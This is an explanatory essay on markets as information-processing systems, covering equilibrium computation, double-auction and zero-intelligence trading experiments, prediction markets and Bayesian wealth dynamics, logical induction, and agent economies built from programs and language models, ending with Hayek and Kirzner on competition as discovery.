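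In 2006 Bruno Codenotti and colleagues showed how to turn any two-player game into an economy whose members want goods in fixed proportions, as Scarf's do, and whose equilibrium prices yield a solution of the game. Around the same time, Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved that solving such games is as hard as any problem in PPAD. A fast method for finding equilibrium prices in every economy of this kind would therefore solve every problem in PPAD quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

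The computer scientist Kamal Jain argued that if a laptop can't find an equilibrium, the market can't either, since the laptop could imitate the market. This seems right, but this kind of hardness concerns the worst cases, and finding an equilibrium is easy in a Fisher market like the one for bread and cloth. Hardness would also matter less if real markets could work well without finding an equilibrium.

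Axtell (2005) argues in *The Complexity of Exchange* that computing prices centrally is so hard that Walras's auctioneer is an implausible picture of a market. In his alternative, people meet in small, temporary groups and trade if it makes them better off, without an auctioneer or a common price.

Suppose A and B have no money this time, and each starts with five loaves and two and a half cloths. A would give up to one cloth per loaf for a little more bread, and B would part with some for as little as a sixth of a cloth per loaf. They can both gain at any rate in between. If B gives A two loaves for one cloth, A then values bread at 0.43 of a cloth per loaf and B at 0.39, so there is little left to gain. If A haggles better and gets the two loaves for half a cloth, the values are 0.57 and 0.33, so they will keep trading and stop at a different allocation, which is better for A than the first.

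In Axtell's model, trading of this kind always settles at an efficient allocation. The number of trades needed grows in proportion to the number of people and to the square of the number of goods. For the same number of goods, a city with twice as many people needs twice as many trades, so the average number of trades per person stays the same. Axtell calls this process a massively parallel, distributed computation, which can be read literally or as a metaphor.

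Trading in small groups is easier than finding an equilibrium because any efficient allocation will do. Which one people reach depends on who met whom and how well they bargained. People pay different prices for the same loaf, and some grow richer at the expense of others. Ghosal and Porter object that Axtell also assumes a high level of information within each bargaining group. Nisan and Segal's result covers every method, so trading in small groups must also fail for goods like radio licences.

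### Whether the intelligence is in the traders or the rules

Most stock and commodity exchanges use a double auction, which falls between a single auctioneer and scattered pairs of traders. Buyers call out bids and sellers call out offers, everyone hears them, and anyone can accept the best one at any time. Vernon Smith tested this arrangement on groups of students from 1955 onwards and reported the results in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962).

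In the first test he reported, 11 buyers each had a card showing the most they could pay, from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. Eleven sellers had cards showing the least they could accept, over the same range. Supply equaled demand at $2.00, with six trades, but nobody saw anyone else's card. If each buyer had been paired with the seller whose card showed the same price, all 22 people could have traded, but no one would have gained anything.

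The class traded for five rounds, with the same cards each time. The average price was $1.80 in the first round and $2.03 in the last. The typical distance of prices from $2.00 fell from 11.8 percent to 3.5 percent. In the last round, the six buyers with the highest limits bought from the six sellers with the lowest, so the market's efficiency, the share of the possible gains that people capture, was 100 percent. Other tests went less smoothly. In one, the predicted price was 3.10, and the average was still 3.32 in the fourth round. Later classes have averaged about 80 percent efficiency over thousands of trading periods.

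Smith later gave the name "Hayek hypothesis" to the general claim that people can realise the gains from trade even if there are few of them, each knows only their own situation, and nobody directs them. Al-Ubaydli, Boettke and Albrecht (2022), in *Testing the Hayek hypothesis*, reviewed experiments outside the usual student laboratory, such as those with professional traders, and found broad support for it. In some settings, however, experienced dealers or more widely publicised prices made markets less efficient.

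Smith's students could learn from earlier prices, so the good results might have been due to their intelligence. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) removed that intelligence by replacing people with programs that made random bids and offers. The only restriction was that the programs could not trade at a loss, so a seller's program picked any number between its cost and 200, and a buyer's picked any number between 0 and what the good was worth to it. The programs had no memory and were not designed to make a profit.

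Prices fluctuated more when programs traded than when people did, but still came close to the equilibrium of 82 to 86. Sunder recalls that efficiency was around 99 percent, almost the same as for his business students. He and Gode spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result. When they let the programs trade at a loss, the good results disappeared.

Smith's cards show why random bidding can work. A buyer with a limit of $3.25 can bid anything up to that, but one with a limit of $1.00 can never bid more than $1.00. High bids therefore come only from buyers who value the good highly, and low offers only from sellers with low costs. These are the people who ought to trade, and they tend to find each other first.

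However, this depends on the details of the market. Sunder describes a simple market in which only one buyer and one seller should trade. With enough random bidders, another bidder will often trade before the right buyer does, and expected efficiency can drop to about 80 percent. Gode and Sunder also let their programs keep drawing new numbers. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this feature and finds that avoiding losses is no longer enough for an efficient result, and that learning helps a great deal.

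*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) draws the usual lesson from these experiments, that a market's efficiency depends much more on its structure than on the sophistication of its traders. But sophisticated traders can also make a market less efficient. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated Smith's first market with AI language models in place of the students. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, average efficiency ranged from 36 to 67 percent, depending on the round. The agents kept improving on the best bid or offer by a single cent to protect their profit, and many rounds ran out of turns before they had agreed on a price. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller, less capable model, accepted deals more readily, at least as a buyer, and average efficiency rose from 79 percent in the first round to 91 percent in the fifth. Longer rounds might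 have raised GPT-5.4's efficiency. Still, Gode and Sunder's random programs did well partly because they never held out for a better price.

All of these markets had only one good. *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) reports an experiment in which people traded in Scarf's three-good economy under double-auction rules. They traded continuously, whereas Walras's auctioneer allows no trade until prices settle. Average prices still moved as Scarf's model predicted, converging in the versions where it predicted convergence and cycling in the predicted direction where it predicted a cycle. Double-auction rules, which can lead people to the right price for a single good, therefore did not prevent the prices of three linked goods from cycling.

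## How betting and trading reward accurate beliefs

A bet moves money from people who judged an event badly to people who judged it better. If the same people keep betting, the better judges have more to stake each time, so their opinions have more influence on the price. In some models this redistribution follows exactly the rule that statisticians use to learn from evidence, and the price becomes more accurate even if no bettor changes their mind.

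### Three bettors and Bayes' rule

Suppose Ines, Jon and Kim bet every day on whether it will rain. They start with 50, 30 and 20, and always put the probability of rain at 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, respectively. Each day they bet all their money, dividing it between the two outcomes according to their beliefs, so Ines puts 80 percent of hers on rain and 20 percent on a dry day. They then share the pot of 100 in proportion to how much each of them bet on the correct outcome.

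| Bettor | Wealth | Probability of rain | Staked on rain | Staked on dry | Wealth after rain | Wealth after a dry day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 50 | 0.8 | 40 | 10 | 67.8 | 24.4 |
| Jon | 30 | 0.5 | 15 | 15 | 25.4 | 36.6 |
| Kim | 20 | 0.2 | 4 | 16 | 6.8 | 39.0 |

Together they stake 59 on rain, so a ticket that pays 1 if it rains costs 0.59. That price is also the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth: (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.59. If it rains, Ines gets 40/59 of the pot, or about 67.8. Her larger share of the wealth gives her more influence on the next day's price, which is about 0.68. If it stays dry, the next day's price is about 0.46.

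Each bettor's new wealth is their old wealth times the probability they gave to what happened, divided by the price of that outcome. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs based on evidence. Suppose a statistician thinks one of the three must be right about the chance of rain, and gives Ines a 50 percent chance of being the one, Jon 30 percent and Kim 20 percent. When it rains, she multiplies each figure by the probability that person gave to rain and divides by the sum of the results, 0.59, to get 67.8, 25.4 and 6.8 percent. The bettors' wealth before the bet corresponds to her prior beliefs, and their wealth after it to her revised beliefs.

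Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, proved that this holds for any number of people who follow the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing stakes so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. (Splitting all one's money according to belief is equivalent.) They also compared the price with the best single bettor, using a penalty of −ln *p* for each forecast, where *p* is the probability it gave to what happened. If the first day is rainy, the penalty is 0.22 for Ines and 0.53 for the price. Over any number of days, whatever the weather, the price's total penalty can exceed a bettor's by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is that bettor's starting share of the money. For Ines, this limit is ln 2, or about 0.69.

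To prove this, let *L* be the price's total penalty and *L*ᵢ the bettor's. The bettor's share of the money has gone from *w* to *w* × e^(*L* − *L*ᵢ), and nobody's share can be more than 1. This limits how much a rich bettor with bad forecasts can hurt the price's accuracy. Suppose someone with 99 percent of the money always gives a probability of 0.5, and someone with the other 1 percent always gives 0.8, which is correct. After about 24 bets, the two should be roughly equally rich.

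Beygelzimer and her co-authors also simulated 100 bettors with equal starting wealth, who bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 0.5. Each bettor had a fixed belief about that probability, and the beliefs were scattered between 0 and 1. In one run the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and by then bettors whose belief was near two thirds held most of the money. Over 150 rounds the price stayed very close to the share of rounds in which the event had happened so far. Since the bettors never changed their beliefs, the record of past events was stored in how the money was distributed among them.

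All this depends on people betting according to their own beliefs. Cautious bettors often stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount, which is equivalent to moving their belief part of the way towards the price. When the simulated bettors staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept fluctuating because recent events affected it more than older ones. Someone who thinks the price already reflects everything other people know has no reason to bet. Similarly, trade disappeared in Grossman and Stiglitz's market when they removed the noise.

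### When accuracy and profit come apart

Whether accuracy pays also depends on how people bet and how accuracy is measured. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three outcomes whose true chances are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The market's prices are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and a forecaster's probabilities are 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. Both are badly wrong, but the forecaster's squared errors add up to slightly less than the market's (0.92 against 0.98). Yet if she divides her money among the outcomes in proportion to her probabilities, she can expect to get back only 0.72 for every 1 she stakes.

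This doesn't contradict the result about Kelly bettors, because the forecaster is less accurate than the market by the logarithmic penalty (about 2.73 against 2.09), and that is the measure that betting according to belief suits. Gu and colleagues prove that every standard measure of accuracy has its own betting rule, which makes money on average whenever the forecaster is more accurate than the price by that measure, as long as her bets don't move the price much. For squared errors, the rule is to buy each outcome in proportion to how far her belief is above the price, and to sell it if her belief is below. The same forecaster would make a profit with this rule.

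People can also make money with forecasts that are less accurate than the market price. If a ticket costs 0.5 and the true probability is 0.6, someone who thinks it is 0.9 will buy the ticket and profit on average, even though the price was closer to the truth. A trader's profits are therefore imperfect evidence of good judgement, even over many bets.

### Which traders survive

Ines, Jon and Kim never spend their winnings. In a real economy people live off their wealth, and someone who spends quickly can fall behind despite making better forecasts. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) worked out who survives in the long run, meaning whose share of consumption does not shrink towards zero.

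They assume that markets are complete, so that people can buy a claim in advance on every possible turn of events. Survival then depends on only two things. One is patience, measured by the discount factor β, which is how much a person values consumption next year relative to this year. The other is the distance between the person's beliefs and the truth. If an event has a true probability π and someone believes *p*, the distance is

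*D* = π ln(π/*p*) + (1 − π) ln((1 − π)/(1 − *p*)).

This is the average amount by which the logarithmic penalty for saying *p* exceeds the penalty for saying π. In the simplest case, with odds that never change and a total supply of goods that stays within bounds, a trader vanishes if anyone else has a higher value of

ln β − *D*.

Suppose each trader spends a share 1 − β of their wealth every year and bets the rest in proportion to the probability they give each outcome. Their wealth is then multiplied by β times the probability they gave the actual outcome, divided by the price of a bet on it. Everyone faces the same price, so over many years traders' ranking by wealth depends on β and on how well their beliefs fit what happens. Blume and Easley's result is more general, because in complete markets it makes no difference how much people dislike risk.

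Suppose the true probability is 0.6. Vera believes 0.6 and has a discount factor of 0.95. Otto believes 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.98. Vera's *D* is zero, so her score is ln 0.95, or −0.051. Otto's *D* is 0.020, so his score is −0.020 − 0.020 = −0.040. Because his score is higher, Otto ends up with nearly all the wealth, and the price settles near his mistaken 0.5. If they were equally patient, Vera would end up with nearly all the wealth instead.

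Among equally patient traders, then, the market favours those with accurate beliefs. It also favours those who learn by Bayes' rule, provided they didn't rule out the truth at the start. If several traders learn this way, the one with the fewest unknown quantities to estimate wins, because everyone makes errors while learning and those with more to estimate make more of them.

Blume and Easley show that these conclusions can fail when markets are incomplete. For example, two farmers might be able to save at a fixed rate of interest but not insure against drought. If one of them overestimates how often droughts come, he saves more and grows richer. His mistake doesn't lose him money, because there is no market where others can bet against him. How much he saves also depends on how badly he wants to avoid a lean year, so attitudes to risk now affect who survives.

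Since no real economy offers a contract on everything that might happen, the theorem doesn't show that the rich are usually right. It is more useful as a list of what has to hold before wealth is good evidence of judgement. (Selection among firms adds further complications, because a firm's profits depend on much besides its forecasts.)

### Paying people to correct a price

Someone who knows a price is wrong can profit only if somebody will trade with them, and on an obscure subject there may be no one. The American economist Robin Hanson solved this with the market scoring rule, in which a sponsor provides a program that is always ready to trade and the sponsor covers the program's losses. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) explains how it works.

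The program displays a probability for each outcome. Anyone can change the probabilities, and is paid according to whether the change was an improvement. In the most popular version, a person who changes the probability of an outcome from *p* to *p*′ receives

*b* ln(*p*′/*p*)

if that outcome occurs. The sponsor chooses *b*, which sets the size of the stakes. If the result is negative, the person pays.

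When *b* = 100 and the program gives an event a probability of 0.5, someone who raises it to 0.8 gains 47.0 if the event happens and loses 91.6 if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is 0.8, she expects to gain about 19.3. With the same belief, she would expect to gain only 14.8 by raising it to 0.9. Her best move is always to set the probability to what she believes, at least if she won't trade again later.

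Each trader in effect pays off the one before. If a second trader lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.6 and the event happens, he owes 28.8, which covers part of the first trader's 47.0. The sponsor pays the remaining 18.2, the same as if one person had moved the probability from 0.5 to 0.6. So what the sponsor pays depends only on the first and last probabilities. If all *N* outcomes start out equally likely, the sponsor knows in advance that the information will cost at most *b* ln *N*, or 69.3 in this example.

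People can also trade ordinary shares with the program, each of which pays 1 if its outcome occurs. If traders hold *q*ᵢ shares of outcome *i*, its price is

e^(*q*ᵢ/*b*) / Σ e^(*q*ⱼ/*b*).

Chen and Vaughan noticed that computer scientists already used this formula for a different problem. Each day, an algorithm assigns *N* experts weights that add up to 1. Each expert then incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and the algorithm's loss is the weighted average. A standard method, Weighted Majority, gives each expert a weight proportional to e^(−η*L*), where *L* is the expert's total loss so far and η sets how fast the weights change. If η is 0.1, an expert whose total loss is 10 higher than another's gets about 37 percent of the other's weight.

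The market becomes this algorithm if each expert is an outcome and, whenever expert *i* loses ℓ, somebody sells the program εℓ shares of outcome *i*, where ε is a small number. The program's prices then equal the algorithm's weights.

The proof that the algorithm works follows the money. The program buys the shares at its current prices, so by the end it has paid out about ε times the algorithm's total loss. If outcome *i* comes up, the shares it holds are worth ε times expert *i*'s total loss. The difference is what the program has lost, and it can never lose more than *b* ln *N*. The algorithm's loss therefore can't be much greater than the best expert's. After allowing for the small price changes during each sale, and choosing ε well, the gap after *T* days is at most

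2√(*T* ln *N*).

With ten experts and 10,000 days, this is about 303, or 0.03 a day. The guarantee holds even if an enemy chooses the losses.

The match goes well beyond this one formula. A simpler algorithm, which trusts only the expert with the best record so far, can back the wrong one every day if two experts take turns being right. A family of methods called Follow the Regularized Leader prevents this by adding a term that keeps the weights from jumping. Chen and Vaughan proved that each such method corresponds to a market maker whose cost function is convex, meaning roughly that buying more of an outcome never lowers its price. Choosing how the market sets prices is therefore mathematically the same as choosing how the algorithm avoids sudden changes.

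A market can learn in this precise sense, but it is guaranteed only to keep up with the best expert or bettor. If every trader is ignorant, the price will be only as good as the least ignorant of them. The largest prediction markets also don't work this way now. Gu and colleagues note that Kalshi and Polymarket match buyers with sellers through an order book, so a trader faces whatever prices other people offer.

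### Betting on mathematics

People can also be uncertain about things they could in principle work out, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the digit is a 7, every true statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of the sum.

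*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a market to describe a more realistic reasoner. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities are the prices, so if it gives a statement a probability of 50 percent, traders can buy or sell the share at 50 cents. A slow process keeps proving theorems, and the reasoner should assign good probabilities before the proofs arrive.

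The traders are computer programs. The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no trading program that runs reasonably fast (in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents for later and later digits. A simple program could sell every such share and make an average of about 5 cents on each, without limit. So the price has to approach 10 cents, unless some quick method can predict the digits, in which case another program would profit from using it. Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other good properties from this one condition. For example, the reasoner's beliefs become consistent in the limit, and it learns to trust its future opinions more than its present ones.

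Such a reasoner exists, and a computer could run it. The algorithm combines the trades of more and more programs, each with a limited budget, and looks for prices at which the combined trades can gain almost nothing. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that these prices exist, much as one did for Arrow and Debreu's equilibrium.

Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, so their shares might never pay out. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if a share paid only when a proof appeared, its price would measure whether the statement is provable, not whether it is true. Logical induction avoids this by valuing traders' holdings in every possible world that fits what has been proved so far. A statement and its opposite can then have probabilities that add up to 1, even if neither is ever proved.

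Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical. It uses enormous resources, and its guarantees may take an extremely long time to apply. But they showed that resistance to exploitation by traders is enough to produce much of what people mean by reasoning well.

### Programs that pay one another

In all these markets, traders find out fairly directly whether they were right. Many tasks give no such feedback. When a chess program wins after 40 moves, the win doesn't show which moves helped. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem, and in the 1980s the American computer scientist John Holland tried to solve it with payments. In his bucket brigade algorithm, many simple rules bid for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the rule that acted just before it, and the rules active at the end get the reward.

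Suppose three rules act in turn and the last one earns 100. At first only the third rule makes money. Other rules can then profit by outbidding it for its turn, so bids rise towards 100. The second rule receives the winning bid, so it earns nearly 100 for setting up a good position. The first rule then gains in the same way. Value passes back along the chain, although no rule contains the whole plan.

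In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) write that Holland's systems never linked rules into long chains that solved interesting problems. They blame unclear ownership. Many rules were active at once and shared the reward, so a rule could make money by being active when the reward was paid, even if what it did made success less likely.

In 1996, Eric Baum of the NEC Research Institute in Princeton had proposed a stricter economy, called Hayek, in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*. In the 2000 version, each agent is a small program with some money. At every step, the agents bid for the entire world, meaning the puzzle in its current state. The winner pays the previous owner, makes its moves, and keeps any reward plus whatever the next owner pays. Agents that get rich create slightly altered copies of themselves,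 give the copies some starting money, and take a share of their profits. The system deletes agents whose money falls below the amount they started with.

Baum and Durdanovic tested the machine on Blocks World, where a program must copy a stack of coloured blocks using only three stacks, and gets a reward only when the copy is complete. Starting from random code, the economy learned to solve almost all problems with stacks 200 blocks high, while the competing methods managed stacks of eight blocks at most. It also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube and solved 15 puzzles from Rush Hour, a commercial sliding-car game.

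### Why money and property matter

Under the Hayek machine's rules, each valuable thing belongs to an agent, no agent has to sell, and any money one agent pays goes to another. Agents that accept trades that lose them money go broke and disappear. If the remaining agents avoid such trades, a newcomer can make money only by increasing what the whole group earns from the world. Any other gain would have to come from another agent, which would refuse the trade.

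Baum and Durdanovic tested what happened when their economy did not conserve money. When they let money appear from nowhere, the agents evolved to collect it and stopped solving puzzles. When too much money leaked out, agents could no longer earn a living by doing useful work, and the economy collapsed into more or less random programs.

In one experiment, researchers weakened property rights with what looks like a minor change. Normally, the agent that owns the world can keep it by outbidding everyone, which costs nothing because the owner pays itself. In the altered version, each bidder's chance of winning was proportional to its bid, so an owner could lose the world to an agent that valued it less. Economies with this rule never solved problems of more than six blocks and made no progress on Rubik's cube.

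The experiments are good evidence that credit assignment by payment is fragile. They are weaker evidence about property among people, although Baum and Durdanovic thought their argument applied to real economies too. In the machine, one agent at a time owns the whole world, so no two agents act at once and none can harm bystanders, as a smelter does with its smoke.

### A proof, with a catch

*Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof that selfish bidding can lead to the best plan in a version of such an economy. In this version, agents bid in a Vickrey auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding less than the prize is worth risks losing it without lowering the price, and bidding more risks overpaying, so agents do best by bidding exactly what the prize is worth to them. For each agent, that is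 the immediate reward it expects plus what the next agent will pay.

But the seller receives the highest bid while the buyer pays only the second-highest, so money from outside the system must cover the difference. An agent can then bid far more than a position is worth at no cost. Suppose one agent values a position at 1 and another values it at 2. It is stable for the first to bid 100 and the second to bid 0, because the first wins and pays nothing, and the second would have to pay 100 to take its place. The agent that sold the position receives 100 for something worth 2 at most, which Chang and colleagues call a market bubble.

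Chang and colleagues' remedy is to give every agent a clone with the same abilities. The top two bids are then equal, so the buyer pays exactly what the seller receives. They proved that in this cloned society it is an equilibrium for every agent to bid the true long-run value of its action, and that these bids produce the best overall plan. The proof does not establish whether agents that learn by trial and error will reach this equilibrium.

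The agents did fairly well in small tests. In one, they had to walk along a row of six positions to a reward at the far end. They learned the best route only when they had clones, and learned it most quickly when buyers paid and sellers received the second-highest bid. In another test, agents rotated and shifted images of handwritten digits to straighten them for an existing program, which then read about 93 percent correctly. A cloned society also adapted faster than a single learner when the goal in a two-room maze moved.

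### Economies of language models

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Hayek machine with language models as the agents. The agents are copies of one model that differ only in their written instructions. Rich agents produce new agents with variants of their instructions, and corrected versions replace bankrupt agents. Every new agent gets a bid slightly above its rivals' so that it acts at least once before competition determines whether it survives.

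On a set of mathematics problems, a group of agents limited to short answers averaged 43.9 percent correct, worse than the 51.9 percent for the same model working alone. In its best run, the group improved from 15.9 percent to 57.0 percent. The agent economy did better on questions about company accounts, averaging 52.5 percent against 45.0 for a single agent. On these questions, Qi and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. The average was 48.0 without auctions, 33.5 when successful agents could not multiply, and 26.0 when failed ones were not replaced. Most of the benefit seems to have come from selection, and only a little from prices.

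The models in these economies never change, but *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) uses payments to train models. Each agent's bid is a fraction of what its work turns out to be worth. If three agents act in turn, each bids 0.6 and the final reward is 1, the third agent keeps 0.4 and passes 0.6 back to the second. The second keeps 0.24 and passes 0.36 back to the first, which keeps 0.144. Training then strengthens each agent's behaviour according to how much it kept.

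Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, object to the clones in Chang's proof in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026). If two identical agents bid against each other, the winner pays exactly what the job is worth and makes no profit. Outside a laboratory, an agent's owner would have no reason to enter such a market, let alone give a competitor a copy of the agent. But having no competitors is worse. They built a market in which agents translate a text through a chain of languages. Where only one agent could do the next step, it bid next to nothing. The agents before it could not cover their costs and went bankrupt, and the failure spread back along the chain. With four competitors at each step, whose costs differed somewhat, the market worked under every auction and bidding method they tried.

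They then had agents built on a small Gemini model search separate collections of documents and sell their findings to an agent that wrote the answer. The market got 73.4 percent of questions right. One agent using the same small model got 48.4 percent, and one using a larger model got 78.8 percent at about ten times the market's cost. When the agents learned to bid with a different standard method, the market got only 40 percent. On a test that required combining facts from several paragraphs, the market only tied with the single small-model agent, at about 85 percent. The markets also had some central help in both tests, from another model that scored each agent's relevance before the bidding began. In the first test, that model accounted for nearly half of the cost.

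## How rivalry uncovers facts nobody knew

The traders and bettors described so far competed over questions someone else set. Plott and Sunder knew which state had come up, and the weather settled Ines's bets. In business, nobody sets the questions. A furniture maker doesn't know whether there is a cheaper way to join chair legs, or whether anyone would buy a three-legged chair. Hayek's 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, is about competition under this kind of ignorance.

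### Contests with an unknown winner

Hayek observes that nobody would hold a race, an examination or a poetry competition if they already knew who would win. He therefore treats competition as a way of finding facts that would otherwise stay unknown, or at least unused. These facts include which things count as goods, since sawdust, for example, is waste until someone finds a buyer for it.

Prices show people where it is worth looking. Hayek says that much of what a person knows is an ability to spot certain conditions, and they could not have listed it for a government office beforehand. A carpenter may recognise good timber in a derelict barn, but she has reason to look only once old timber fetches a high price.

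If competition is useful only when its outcome is unpredictable, it is bound to disappoint some people. Hayek accepted this and thought the disappointment helped people correct their expectations. For example, if ten cafés open in a town that can support seven, three of them close, and the next person to open a café has a better idea of how many customers there are. In 1936 Hayek had been unable to explain how people's expectations come to fit together. By 1968 he thought this happened through failed plans, a process he compared to negative feedback, the principle behind a thermostat.

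The lecture covers less than its title suggests. Hayek mostly considers an economy where people already know the main techniques and have to keep adjusting to small changes. He says in passing that he will not discuss how competition contributes to technological progress.

### Can anyone test this?

Hayek concluded that nobody can verify the theory of competition in the cases where it is of interest, because if nobody knows the facts beforehand, nobody can measure what share of them competition has found. An experimenter could hide some facts and see whether people find them, but Hayek thought the result would be "of little interest". The only test he allowed was to compare whole societies, and he believed history had already settled the matter in favour of competition. He thought science was in the same position, since people trust its methods only because they have worked better than others.

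This proves less than Hayek wanted. It shows that nobody can measure how far competition falls short of finding everything, but researchers can compare two procedures without knowing that. A medical trial can show which of two treatments works better even when doctors don't know the best possible treatment. Hayek himself had judged markets against the alternatives, not against an ideal. By that standard, researchers can test competition case by case, for example by giving the same problem to a small group of rivals and to a large one.

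The test he did allow is weak because societies differ in many ways besides how much competition they permit. He also warned that fast growth is often a sign of bad policies in the past, because a country with many unused opportunities has more room to grow. That may be true, but it lets a defender of competition easily explain away any planned economy that grows quickly. He pointed out that it is hard to think of a better or cheaper way to serve customers where competition is effective. But it would seem just as hard if good opportunities existed and nobody had noticed them.

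Still, Hayek's theory can be partly tested. He thought economists could predict general patterns, though not particular events, and he made some such predictions himself. For example, he expected studies to find a strong link between economic growth and how freely wages in different jobs can move relative to one another. He knew of no such studies, but a contrary result would have counted against his theory.

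Vernon Smith was astounded that Hayek dismissed experiments, because he thought Hayek had described the right experiment without seeing what it was for. Irwin and Yuengert (2016), in *The Laboratory as a Discovery Process?*, argue that Hayek had better reasons than Smith allowed. The experimenter decides what people trade and what it is worth to each of them, and needs those values to calculate efficiency. For Hayek, both are among the things that competition is supposed to reveal. He also thought that people's wants change as they trade, which makes it unclear whether to judge the outcome by their earlier wants or their later ones. In his later work he judged markets by how many people they can keep alive and how much freedom they give people to pursue their own aims.

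Smith has the stronger point about method. Someone can validly test a metal detector on coins they buried themselves. In the same way, Smith's markets test whether trading can bring together facts that people already have. But his students read their values off a card, and none of them had to find out whether anybody wanted the good. Hayek was right that the experiment can show little about that kind of discovery.

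### Competition and rational conduct

Hayek later argued that competition makes people more rational, so it does not need them to start out with the rationality that economists often assume. Suppose one baker works out what each kind of loaf costs her, finds that she loses money on rye, and changes her prices. Her rivals may never have kept accounts, but once she starts taking their customers, they have to learn or lose business.

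*Competition as a Discovery Procedure* already contains most of this argument. Hayek believed that the share of people willing to try something new is about the same everywhere, and that poor countries seem to lack entrepreneurs because custom or the majority holds such people back. Where would-be entrepreneurs are free to experiment, everyone else must imitate them. He called this an impersonal kind of coercion, and thought it was one of the main reasons people dislike competition.

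Gode and Sunder's random bidders show that a market can work without rational traders, but not that competition makes anyone more rational. Competition can do that only if mistakes are expensive and rivals can see what the successful person did right. Otherwise, the baker's rivals might copy her new shop sign instead of her accounts. Otto grew rich through patience, so he would also have been a poor person to imitate in judging probabilities.

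### Noticing, creating and stumbling on things

Hayek does not say much about how a new fact first comes to light. Israel Kirzner, an economist who had studied under Mises, thought it depended mainly on alertness. Suppose the same chair sells for 40 in one town and 60 in the next. Someone notices, buys chairs in the first town and sells them in the second, and the two prices move closer together. This entrepreneur makes no chairs, but has an opportunity because buyers in the second town were paying more than they needed to.

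*Creativity and/or Alertness* (Kirzner, 1999) extends the idea to production, where the gap is between what the wood and labour for a chair cost today and what the chair will sell for next year. Nobody can look up next year's price, so the entrepreneur also needs imagination and nerve. For Kirzner, someone who imagines a better product but doesn't believe in it enough to act has not really seen the opportunity.

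In 1942 the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter had described the entrepreneur as a leader who breaks with routine and introduces new products or new ways of organising work. These drive out the old ones, a process he named creative destruction. Schumpeter's entrepreneurs push an economy away from equilibrium, while Kirzner's bring it closer.

Kirzner tried to fit both into one account with the example of the motor car. He argued that even when carriage makers seemed prosperous, just before the car arrived, people already had the means to build something cheaper and faster, so money spent on carriages was being wasted, and the car makers noticed. He seems right that inventors respond to a chance of profit, but calling the car a gap that somebody noticed is a stretch. If every possible invention counts as an existing gap, no economy has ever been near equilibrium, and any successful invention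 counts as a step towards it. Kirzner admits that economists don't ordinarily use the word "equilibrium" this way.

People can also find things by blind trial and error. A baker forgets some dough overnight and the bread turns out better. She only has to recognise that the result is good, without having noticed a gap or had a vision.

Additional rivals contribute more when discovery takes trial and error than when it only takes noticing a price gap. One alert trader can close most of the price gap between two towns, so a second mainly makes it close sooner. A planning board with a full list of prices could also have spotted that gap, but it could not have found the motor car on any such list. With trial and error, each additional person who tries something different adds another chance of success.

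### Why several attempts beat one

Suppose firms are looking for a cheaper way to make chairs. Each attempt costs 8,000 and leads to a method that saves between 0 and 120,000, with every amount in that range equally likely. One attempt saves 60,000 on average. With several independent attempts, everyone can use the best method and ignore the rest. If there are *n* attempts, the best one saves on average

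120,000 × *n* / (*n* + 1).

Placing *n* random points on a line divides it into *n* + 1 pieces that are equally long on average, and the best attempt is the last point before the end.

| Attempts | Expected best saving | Total cost | Gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 8,000 | 52,000 |
| 2 | 80,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
| 3 | 90,000 | 24,000 | 66,000 |
| 4 | 96,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
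| 14 | 112,000 | 112,000 | 0 |

The expected best result keeps rising even though no firm has become cleverer. How much it rises depends on how uncertain the outcome is. If every attempt were sure to save between 50,000 and 70,000, a second attempt would raise the expected best by only about 3,300, which is less than it costs. The attempts also have to be different, because three firms that all try the same idea will spend 24,000 to learn what one could have learned for 8,000.

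Three attempts are best here, but more than three firms may enter. If the winner keeps the whole saving, firms will enter as long as their chance of winning justifies spending 8,000. Entry stops at 14 firms, which together spend everything they can expect to gain. Each firm counts the prize it might win but ignores that another firm would usually have won it anyway. If customers get half of the saving, only six firms enter, and the expected gain after costs is about 55,000.

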